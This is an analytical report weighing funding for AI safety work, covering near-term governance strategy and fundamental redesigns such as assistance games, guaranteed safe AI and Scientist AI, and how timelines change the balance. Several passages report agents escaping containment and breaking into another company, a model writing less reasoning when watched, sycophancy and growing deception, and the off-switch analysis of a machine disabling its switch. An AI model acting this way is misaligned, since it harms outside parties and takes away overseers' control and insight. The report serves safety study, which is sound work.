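### Aiming for milestones

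Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gives a reason to aim for partial progress. He separates the difficulty of the alignment problem, which nobody can change, from society's competence at dealing with it, which people can improve. If $P(i)$ is the probability that the problem has difficulty $i$, and $C(i)$ is the chance of avoiding disaster at that difficulty, the overall chance of avoiding disaster is

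$$\sum_i P(i)\,C(i)$$

Suppose the problem has a 40% chance of being easy, a 40% chance of being moderately hard and a 20% chance of being very hard. Suppose also that society would avoid disaster 95% of the time in the easy case, 50% in the moderate case and 5% in the very hard case. The overall chance of avoiding disaster is then 59%. A project that adds ten percentage points in the moderate case raises this by four points, while one that adds ten points in the very hard case raises it by two.

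Carlsmith concludes that ensuring safety even in the worst case may not be the best use of additional resources. For example, people who concentrate on provably safe systems may invest too little in more ordinary improvements. But this depends on how likely each level of difficulty is. If there is a 50% chance that the problem is very hard and a 25% chance of each of the other two cases, the project for the very hard case would be worth twice as much as the one for the middle case. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard.

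He suggests planning around intermediate milestones that would make the rest of the path easier. His examples include a global pause, an international coalition concerned with safety, much better forecasts of risk, formal proofs that a system is safe, and whole brain emulation, which would reproduce a human mind in software. The pause, the coalition and the forecasts are near-term strategy, but formal proofs would probably require fundamental redesign, and brain emulation fits none of the three categories. His argument therefore supports intermediate goals in general, only some of which fall in the middle category.

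Funders can usefully ask applicants what people could do after reaching the proposed milestone that they can't do now. A pause, for example, achieves little unless somebody uses the time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues for restraint on the grounds that safety progress takes time.

### Nearcasting

Planning for the middle years requires a picture of them. In Holden Karnofsky's "nearcasting", planners assume that transformative AI, which could dramatically speed up science and technology, arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. His scenario follows an imaginary company, Magma, that expects to build such a system within about a year. Magma can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months to improve safety without a competitor deploying something similar first. Planners can then ask concrete questions, such as which tests Magma should run during the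 delay. They can repeat the exercise every year or two to see which answers change.

The assumption of a familiar world is most plausible if transformative AI arrives soon, which is also when advance planning would help most. The obvious weakness of such planning is that people may reason badly about hypothetical futures. Magma's long delay may be an example, since none of the voluntary pauses of 2026 came close to six months. However, those pauses don't show how long a leading company could have waited.

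Attempts to quantify the scenario have not produced a reliable estimate of the benefit of additional effort. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, one author's estimates imply a 75% chance of an existential catastrophe in Magma's world, and imply that doubling the effort to reduce AI risk would lower this chance by about 2.3 percentage points (a 3% relative reduction). Another author's estimates imply a 44% chance and a reduction of about 0.2 points (0.4% in relative terms). Their best guesses about the benefit differ by a factor of more than ten, although both started from the same scenario.

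Both estimates also cover all work on AI risk, so they don't show how near-term strategy compares with the rest. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world* lists Karnofsky's priorities as a mix of alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI lab, and information security.

### Moving effort from alignment to governance

Stephen Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, does compare near-term strategy with an alternative. He argues that the AI safety community should care less about alignment and more about institutions, for these reasons:

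- Alignment is sufficient for safety only if AI's wider effects on society cause no catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible.
- Transformative technologies tend to spread, so some of the people in control will be malicious or reckless.
- Better alignment can speed up AI development and make misuse more harmful.

Casper would therefore prioritize government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparedness. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which reliably produces energy or destroys cities as its users wish, so the remaining danger of nuclear war comes from institutions.

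One reader replied that alignment is still necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate containment, but inventing better containment still isn't a waste of time. Casper answered that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment. The dispute is therefore partly technical, and many alignment researchers would disagree with his answer.

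Even if both alignment and governance are necessary, Casper could be right about where to put the next unit of effort. Suppose there is a 90% chance that adequate safety methods exist and a 30% chance that everyone who needs them uses them, so the chance of success is 27%. Raising the chance of use by five points adds 4.5 points to the chance of success, while raising the chance that the methods exist by five points adds only 1.5. If the two starting chances were swapped, the next unit should go to alignment.

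The break-in at Hugging Face gives each side some support. The agents' behaviour suggests that current alignment isn't good enough, but OpenAI's weak response to the warning signs in May was an institutional failure.

In a 2026 interview with Shapira, Casper went further and said he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Yet he still spends about half his time on technical work, mainly short-term mitigation in the form of safeguards that users can't easily remove from openly available models. He might move entirely to governance if the field made such safeguards about ten times as robust.

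### The paradigmatic gap

The paradigmatic gap is the risk that safety work done on today's methods becomes irrelevant when the methods change. The idea dates from 2018 and comes with an analogy to New York in the 1890s, which had more than 100,000 horses whose waste threatened public health. A sensible planner would have paid for better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses, and the city had to deal with exhaust fumes and drunk drivers instead. Other problems, such as collisions, remained, but their solutions changed to things like stop lights and airbags.

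The argument about technical preparation included four problems for such work and some assumptions in machine learning that might not last. By late 2026, some of those assumptions had held up less well than the problems.

| Item from 2018 | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Problem: specifying and supervising rewards | Still relevant | A reward based on user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic |
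| Problem: preventing side effects | Still relevant | Agents looking for test answers broke into another company |
| Problem: behaving safely in unfamiliar situations | Relevant in a new form | GPT-6 Astra wrote down less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it |
| Problem: keeping systems under control | Still relevant | An agent escaped again in September |
| Assumption: developers train a system first and deploy it later | Weaker | Agents harmed outsiders during internal runs |
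| Assumption: designers specify what each action does | No longer true of agents | Agents write code and find uses for tools that nobody planned |
| Assumption: each system has a separate, defined task | Weaker | One model handles many kinds of request |
| Assumption: systems learn by small adjustments to numerical parameters | Still true | Developers train frontier models this way |

Some solutions have lasted less well than the problems. In 2017 researchers proposed simple grid worlds as minimum safety checks for agents, but these are a poor guide to agents that browse the web and write software. Training on human preferences, from the same year, became standard practice. But Casper doubts that the community's investment in such methods has improved safety overall, so a solution may stay in use as AI methods change without making AI safer.

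Casper's assessment of past safety agendas is also harsher than the one in the table. He finds that they bear "limited resemblance" to today's main challenges. The two assessments differ partly because he was judging whole agendas, some of them highly theoretical, and detailed research plans are less likely to stay relevant than broad problems such as "keeping systems under control".

The eight years since 2018 have also been an easy test, because nothing has yet replaced neural networks as the car replaced the horse. So the gap is still a reason to discount technical preparation. If there is a 30% chance that the methods change before a project's results are needed, and a change would destroy 60% of the project's value, the expected loss is 18%. Rules and institutions need a smaller discount because they depend less on how a system works. For example, a city can require cab drivers to have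 a licence whether they drive horses or cars.

### How long political gains last

The main risk to institutions is that governments abandon them. Baum recounts a comparison that Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research made between autonomous weapons and unrestricted submarine warfare. The United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare in the 1920s and 1930s but changed its position immediately after the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Asked whether the country would keep opposing autonomous weapons, Schuette replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" Organizations can drop voluntary promises with much less provocation, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

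A measure has to stay in force until the systems it is meant for arrive. A rule with a 20% chance of repeal each year has a 33% chance of lasting five years, compared with 77% if the yearly chance is 5%. An allocator should therefore value a law with an agency to enforce it more than a pledge with the same requirements.

Durable rules can also do lasting harm if badly designed. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical needs of AI governance, warns that poorly designed registration or approval requirements could burden research and favour large companies without making products safe. It attributes this risk to a shortage of technical tools and talent. A funder who takes this seriously could first pay for people who know how to test models, and only then for rules that depend on the tests.

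### Has the middle filled up?

The field has grown a great deal since Parson's and Baum's papers described it in 2019 and 2020. The number of non-technical safety staff rose roughly fivefold between 2022 and 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* reports a record 74 people in its three-month fellowship, and lists the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the employers its programmes' alumni went on to join. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, cites a Stanford report that found AI governance roles grew 17% in 2025. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* describes a busy calendar for policymakers, including a summit in India and the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance.

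These figures show growth, but not whether the field now has as many people as it can use. The governance roles probably include many company employees who check compliance with existing rules. Former fellows may need years to reach positions with real authority, and more summits could leave the same few experts with less time for each.

The amount of useful work has also grown. Karnofsky told Wiblin that AI safety now has large amounts of concrete work ready to begin, whereas it used to consist mostly of theorising and persuasion. But this applies to the whole field, so near-term strategy also has more competition for people and money. The chapter for philanthropists in the Packard Foundation's *AI and Democracy* (2026) has a section headed "A Missing Middle", which is weak evidence that some funders still see a gap.

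### Neglected or worth more?

Extra money may achieve little even in a neglected field. Suppose near-term strategy receives $100 million and mitigation receives $250 million, and each could use $300 million. Near-term strategy is more neglected. But if its next $1 million would pay for reports that few officials read, and the next $1 million for mitigation would pay for a reliable way to stop runaway agents, the money should go to mitigation.

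A crowded field can also offer excellent opportunities. If lawmakers are about to vote on an AI bill and need a technical expert for two weeks, paying for one could be worth more than a year of research in an empty field.

To find out whether the middle is now crowded, an allocator needs evidence about what additional people and money achieve there.

| Where to look | Sign of crowding | Sign of room for more |
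|---|---|---|
| The last grants a funder approved | Much weaker than its best grants | Almost as good as its best grants |
| People finishing fellowships | Many qualified people can't find posts | Agencies can't fill their posts |
| Officials who receive advice | Several groups send them similar drafts | Nobody can answer their technical questions |
| Outside evaluators | Trained teams are waiting for access | Companies offer access but teams lack staff |
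| Governments that hire more AI specialists | They adopt and enforce no more than similar governments | They adopt and enforce more |

The answer may vary within the category. If evaluation teams are waiting for access while a ministry can't find anyone to draft a reporting rule, the next grant should pay for the drafting. The evidence so far offers reasonable support for adding people who can get rules adopted and enforced, but weaker support for more general research on governance. A funder could test this cheaply by asking independent reviewers to rank its last fifty grants without telling them which ones it had nearly rejected.

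## What fundamental redesign would change and what speaks against it

Whether to spend more on near-term strategy also depends on what spending the same money on fundamental redesign could achieve. That is hard to judge because the main redesign proposals exist mostly as theory and small demonstrations.

### Making AI safe and making safe AI

In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it takes the AI system as given. Safety researchers are then like people who have to make an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. He would rather they worked out how to make safe AI, meaning systems whose design prevents them from causing harm.

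A developer who understands a model's parts can predict how it will behave in situations the tests didn't cover, which testing alone doesn't allow. Russell added that systems designed with this understanding would need no testing if their designers did the job properly. That goes too far, since aircraft makers understand why planes fly and still test each new model.

In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell traces the danger to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective. This works in chess, where everyone agrees what winning means, but elsewhere the objective is usually a stand-in for what people want. For example, an algorithm that selects social media posts to maximise clicks can learn to change its users so that their clicks become more predictable.

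Russell argues that large language models pose a further problem because they are trained to imitate people, who have goals, and will probably acquire goals too. For example, a chatbot that urges a user to marry it has picked up a normal human goal that nobody wants a machine to have.

The three best-known redesigns each change a different part of this arrangement. Assistance games leave the machine unsure of its objective, guaranteed safe AI requires a proof before the machine acts, and Scientist AI is meant to have no goals at all.

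### Machines that are unsure what people want

In Russell's version of assistance games, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and its ultimate source of evidence about those preferences is human behavior.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this framework to analyze when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the machine is considering an action, and only the person knows how valuable that action is to her. The machine can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

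Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits for her decision and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it would help and stops it when it would hurt, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine's own objective therefore favors leaving the switch alone, which is worth 4 more than acting at once.

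In general, the machine's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

where $U$ is the value of the action to the person and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action of that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if she always chooses correctly. It is positive whenever the machine believes that the action could turn out either well or badly.

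But people make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6-10e$, which beats acting at once only when $e$ is below 0.4. With the same gains and losses, this limit falls as the machine becomes more confident.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Human error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
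|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In every row, the machine waits only if it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. This is sensible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because the child shouldn't be able to switch it off. But it is alarming if the machine is confident and mistaken, because a machine that is 99% sure a bad plan is good would override anyone it expected to be wrong more than 1% of the time.

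People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible person who allows an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means less reliable choices. Someone who chooses wrongly 27% of the time when 10 is at stake would do so 12% of the time when 20 is at stake. But the model doesn't account for how complicated a plan is, and a person might misjudge an important plan because she can't follow it.

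A machine with almost no information about what people want is easy to stop but of little use, so designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more possible actions, so deference may reduce usefulness most in general-purpose systems.

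The result also assumes that the machine can learn about the action's value only from the person. Suppose that in the first example she errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 5. If the machine could instead disable the switch and find out the action's value by itself, with a deduction of 0.5 for doing so, that option would be worth 5.5 after the deduction, and the machine would no longer have a reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

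Besides the problem of preferences that shift under influence, Russell points out that a real system, unlike the one in the simple game, affects many people whose preferences conflict. It has to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

By July 2024, researchers had an assistance-game system that could work out what a Minecraft player was building and help with it. Russell was encouraged, but said the field was still some distance from offering a replacement for ChatGPT. The off-switch work had ordinary academic funding, including a US National Science Foundation award and support from Open Philanthropy.

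Language models have weakened one reason for the approach. In 2019 leading researchers were debating whether AI could learn human values, but Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that models now understand them "fairly innately" after training on human text. However, a model can understand what people want without trying to bring it about. Assistance games are mainly about what a machine does with its knowledge of people's preferences, so they remain relevant even if learning those preferences has become easier.

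### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a highly capable AI system should act only with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, are among the 17 authors. The guarantee has three components, which a machine that makes DNA to order can illustrate:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen if the system did something. Here it relates DNA sequences to the diseases they could cause.
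- The *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. Here it requires the machine to refuse any sequence that could help produce a pathogen.
- The *verifier* checks the system's output and provides a proof that it meets the specification, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

Engineers could keep a conventional neural network at the centre, even one that nobody understands, and redesign the system around it so that the verifier has to approve what the network does.

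Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. Verifiers run from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and strong guarantees start at level 8. Specifications at level 3 are hand-written rules about a few easily defined properties, while a level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in every situation.

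A safety proof is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proven safe for $n$ steps will remain safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. When $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Operators could approve a system for short periods and check that the world model still fits before each renewal. If they saw signs of a poor fit earlier, they could hand control to a simpler backup system, since just switching off the main one could be dangerous, for example if it was driving a car.

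For the DNA machine, a guarantee would cover some failures and miss others.

| Failure | Would the guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|
| A software bug lets through a sequence that the specification forbids | Yes |
| A sequence turns out to be dangerous in a way the biological model lacks | No, because the world model is wrong |
| Somebody orders a harmful substance that the specification left out | No |
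| Somebody tampers with the machine's chips | Only if the proofs extend to the hardware |
| A laboratory buys a machine without a verifier | No |

The specification is probably the hardest component for a general-purpose system. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the effect of advice depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A rule against advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and a measurable proxy for harm could mislead a system just as a reward can.

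Dalrymple and colleagues accept these difficulties but argue that most other approaches face them too. Ordinary training also needs somebody to define good behaviour, even if only through a reward. They expect better AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict.

Critics may also object that the world is too complicated to model. One reply is that if an AI could carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because people may be unable to check a model that is good enough for planning. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. But the system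 could prove fewer useful actions safe as that range widened.

Later work has not closed this gap. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents a vision of world models that a system can both learn and formally verify. It cites evidence that parts of the idea are feasible, such as methods for measuring how much error a simplified model introduces.

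### How ARIA's programme changed course

The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has supported this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. David Dalrymple, joint lead author of the 2024 paper, designed the programme and was its first director. According to the revised *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* by his successor, Nora Ammann, the original aim was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical work.

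ARIA planned to pay a single team to develop the machine learning that the programme needed. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for this phase, and ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* gives its dates as the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA cancelled the phase in late 2025, shortly before applications closed.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that "every frontier model has more capability than I expected". He thought ARIA probably would not have selected a team anyway. He expected commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, which made a dedicated team less valuable.

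ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems controlled by software. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had been designed around the possibility that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses would not become openly available, and rapid progress had ruled that out. Since May 2026 the programme has focused on cybersecurity and on open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. Dalrymple is now its technical adviser.

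The results so far are modest. One project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the chains, and is working with companies to test applications. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration of the tools was a formally verified firewall that would protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. An AI agent would also find it harder to cheat on this task than on ordinary coding tests, because the proof of correctness has to cover every case.

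A verified firewall would be valuable, but it wouldn't change how anybody builds AI. By the sorting test used here, much of the programme has moved from fundamental redesign to near-term strategy, namely making society more resilient. An allocator who still counts all £59 million as redesign will overestimate how much funding redesign already receives.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. It would be trained to explain what people do and write instead of imitating them. A world model would produce theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions.

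The inference machine considers all the plausible theories, not just the likeliest one. If $T$ is a theory and $D$ is the data, the probability of an outcome $y$ is

$$P(y\mid D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(y\mid T)$$

Suppose an AI agent wants to change a water pump's settings. One theory, with a probability of 90%, implies that the change is harmless. Another, with a probability of 10%, implies a 50% chance of damage. Weighting both theories by their probabilities gives a 5% chance of damage, whereas a system that relied only on the likelier theory would report zero.

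Bengio and colleagues want to use these estimates as a guardrail. The system would check each action an agent proposed and block any whose probability of harm exceeded a limit people had set. The limit would have to allow for the number of actions. If an agent took a million actions, each with a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, it would still cause harm about ten times. They also propose using the system to help scientists with their research and to help researchers build more intelligent AI safely.

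A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world. A published election forecast, for example, can change how people vote, and a system with hidden goals could exploit this. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system make predictions about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also set its training objective independently of its interactions with the real world, so that it couldn't improve its score by changing events.

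They claim that the system would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. This is attractive because, according to evidence they cite, current models become more prone to deception with more training. But the claim describes only a tendency, and developers would still need to know how far a particular trained network was from the best solution.

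People could also turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which of a thousand actions is most likely to achieve some goal, carrying out that action, and asking again. Scientist AI would therefore need access controls even if it had no goals of its own.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build the system. LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). At that rate, roughly $20 million a year, the money would have run out around the end of 2026. The Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant in August 2025 (LawZero, 2025).

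In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) introduced the main result, a paper by Bengio's team that makes a mathematical safety case for an honest predictor with no goals. Later that month, the chip maker Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. The argument for the design is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works in a large model.

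### The case for building safety in

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that safety features cost more when engineers add them late, and that some become impossible to add. The designers of many early internet protocols did not plan for security, which still causes problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika also cite an estimate from a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

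That estimate concerns the timing of decisions, so it doesn't show how much cheaper early safety work is. It also isn't clear that AI is still at an early stage. Companies have spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars on one way of building models, so replacing it now could be an expensive late change. The argument is more persuasive for systems far beyond human ability, which nobody has built.

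Safety work can start early without being fundamental redesign. Hendrycks and Mazeika's example of early work is anomaly detection, which warns operators when a model encounters something unusual. Researchers started on it early in the development of deep learning, and it is more mature as a result, but it doesn't change how developers build models.

A better argument for redesign is that repairs can leave the cause of a fault in place, as the repeated escapes of OpenAI's agents suggest. If agents try to get round their restrictions 1,000 times a year and isolation stops 99% of the attempts, ten succeed. With twenty times as many agents and the same isolation, 200 would succeed. A design that removed the agents' reason to look for gaps would prevent most of the attempts. This argument assumes that the cause lies in how developers build the models. If better training can remove the tendency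 to look for gaps, there is less need for a new design.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridge building to argue for a deeper understanding. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers kept building bridges and learning from collapses while the theory improved, so the example supports working on theory alongside practice rather than waiting for theory to be complete.

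Redesign could also become cheaper than testing if its methods are reused across enough models. Suppose thorough testing costs $50 million for every new model, while specifications and proof methods cost $300 million to develop and $5 million to apply to each model. The proofs would then be cheaper overall from the seventh model onwards. They might also help rival companies or countries trust one another, since each could check the other's proofs.

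Finally, a finished prototype might help in a crisis even if no company wants it today. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote an economist's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". After a disaster, a government that wanted to stop companies from using dangerous agents could offer them a working alternative.

### Why developers might not adopt it

A new design has to compete with models that companies have been improving for years. Deference and proofs may make a system slower or less useful. Customers can easily see these drawbacks but may never learn of the accidents that were prevented. Russell estimates that AI with general human-level ability would be worth at least $15 quadrillion, so investors have a strong reason to favour whichever approach seems likely to produce it first.

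ARIA cancelled its machine-learning team before the work began, which shows how quickly commercial progress can overtake a specialised project. But the same progress could help fundamental redesign, because AI that writes formal proofs well would greatly reduce the work of verification. Funders may therefore do better to pay for specifications and proof-checking tools than for models that companies will soon surpass.

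No promise or law as of 2026 requires developers to adopt a safer design. Russell compares the AI industry to an imaginary aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks for proof that the birds won't eat people or drop them in the ocean, the breeders lobby to abolish the rules. He thinks AI companies similarly complain that they can't prove their systems safe, although they chose a technology that makes proof impossible.

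Russell proposes banning a few clearly unacceptable behaviours by AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers, and requiring developers to prove that their systems won't do these things. This avoids having to define safety in general. He would also have computer chips run only software that comes with a valid proof, using a 1990s idea called proof-carrying code. But governments would need to require such chips widely, because a developer could otherwise buy chips that run anything.

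Redesign research could make ordinary AI more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a better world model makes an agent more capable as well as less likely to cause unintended harm. A company could adopt the better world model but leave out the verifier because it slows the system down. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much their work improves general ability as well as safety, and funders could require this of redesign projects.

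Even a successful design might come too late, and this depends on how soon much more capable systems arrive.

### Dalrymple's lower estimate of the risk

In January 2026 Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer reports that he found current models more aligned than he had expected. He is also optimistic about using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. His change of view is significant because he had good reason to believe in redesign, having led a major paper on it and ARIA's programme.

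He didn't give up on formal guarantees. When ARIA changed course, it said it still believed in the programme's vision, and he still advises it. An estimate of 5% still means a one in twenty chance of extinction.

Others remain much more worried. Russell said in December 2025 that safe AI was possible, but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. He didn't expect them to do this without regulation. Making a 5% risk a million times smaller would leave a risk of one in 20 million. If each round of repairs cut the risk to a tenth, six rounds would be enough, but each would have to fix faults that the previous ones had missed.

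Bengio still considers the present approach dangerous. In July 2026, LawZero warned that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can quietly become goal-directed. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers still put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

People who think the risk is high don't always support redesign. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, yet his company builds its models in the usual way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that political will, international coordination and much more spending on safety could reduce the risk of extinction from misaligned AI to 7%, which is an argument for several kinds of effort.

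All these figures are personal judgements, and even if Dalrymple's are accurate, the value of redesign depends on what the remaining risk consists of. If redesign could remove a tenth of the risk whatever its source, it would be worth 4.5 percentage points at a risk of 45% and 0.65 points at 6.5%. But the risk may have fallen mainly because ordinary methods now look good enough for the easier problems. The remaining 6.5% might then come mostly from problems those methods can't handle, such as controlling systems far more intelligent than people. If redesign could remove half of that 6.5%, it would still be worth 3.25 points.

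## How expected timelines change the split

A safer design that takes researchers eight years to finish may do no good if dangerous AI arrives in five. Repairs to current systems help within weeks or months, near-term strategy usually takes a few years, and fundamental redesign probably takes longest. The sooner people expect dangerous capabilities, the stronger their case for putting effort into the faster work.

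### The chance of finishing first

Suppose dangerous capabilities have the same chance, $h$, of arriving in any year in which they haven't arrived already. A project that takes $T$ years then finishes before they arrive with probability

$$(1-h)^T$$

| Yearly chance of arrival | Two-year project finishes first | Eight-year project finishes first | How many times as valuable the eight-year project must be |
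|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 17% | 3.8 |
| 4% | 92% | 72% | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that both projects cost the same and counts their value only if they finish in time. For example, a two-year project to write a reporting rule might be worth 10 units and an eight-year verification project 25. At a yearly chance of 20%, the rule has an expected value of 6.4 and the verification project 4.2. At 4%, the figures are 9.2 and 18, so the funder should switch to the verification project.

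Few people are sure of the yearly chance, and averaging the possible values gives the wrong multiple. If 20% and 4% are equally likely, the two-year project finishes first 78% of the time and the eight-year project 44%, so the multiple is 1.8. Using the average, 12%, would give 2.2. Uncertainty favours slow projects because most of their value comes from cases where AI takes a long time.

### What the sum leaves out

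Long projects often produce something useful before they finish. The verified firewall that ARIA's programme is meant to demonstrate would be one such partial result. If an eight-year project delivers 30% of its value after four years, the multiple at a yearly chance of 20% falls from 3.8 to 2.7. But companies also need time to adopt a finished design. If adoption takes two years, the eight-year project's chance of being in time falls from 17% to 11%.

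Extra money may not make a project much faster. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) compared some research to a skyscraper, whose builders must finish one storey before starting the next. If five of the eight years consist of such steps and more staff can halve only the other three, the project still takes six and a half years, and its chance of finishing first rises only to 23%. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others he considered, and didn't know how many years early such research should start.

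The calculation also uses a fixed yearly chance, although some measures aim to lower it. Suppose a pacing law takes two years to pass and then halves the yearly chance from 20% to 10%. The eight-year project's chance of finishing first doubles to 34%, while the two-year project's chance stays the same because the project is finished by the time the law passes.

### What the forecasts are about

Published forecasts can suggest a value for the yearly chance, but they concern different events. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

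In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord sets a much more demanding threshold. He asks when AI will both be able to take over the world if it is misaligned and be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He also reports that on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period.

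The last two columns of this table apply the constant-chance formula to each forecast.

| Forecast | Event | Implied yearly chance | Multiple for the eight-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026: median of mid-2028 | Automated coder | 27% | 6.6 |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026: median of mid-2030 | Automated coder | 15% | 2.7 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026: 60% by January 2030 | Automated coder | 24% | 5.0 |
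| Metaculus: about five years away, treated as a median | AGI | 13% | 2.3 |
| Ord, March 2026: 20% within five years | AI that transforms the world | 4.4% | 1.3 |

An automated coder would not necessarily be dangerous, so anyone who uses its date as the deadline will undervalue slow work unless they expect the later stages to follow very quickly. Kokotajlo has also forecast when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Forethought presents it, his forecast gives a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Interpolating between those dates gives a two-year project a 79% chance of finishing before such AI arrives, and an eight-year project a 33% chance. The two-year project is then 2.4 times as likely to finish in time, instead of 6.6 times, even though Kokotajlo is one of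 the best-known advocates of short timelines.

In August, AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Governments and companies may slow it down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for a while in 2026, so the actual dates could be later. The group was somewhat more confident than before because three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. The methods separately extrapolate the length of programming tasks AI can complete, the speedup AI gives programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. But all three rely on guessed parameters, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

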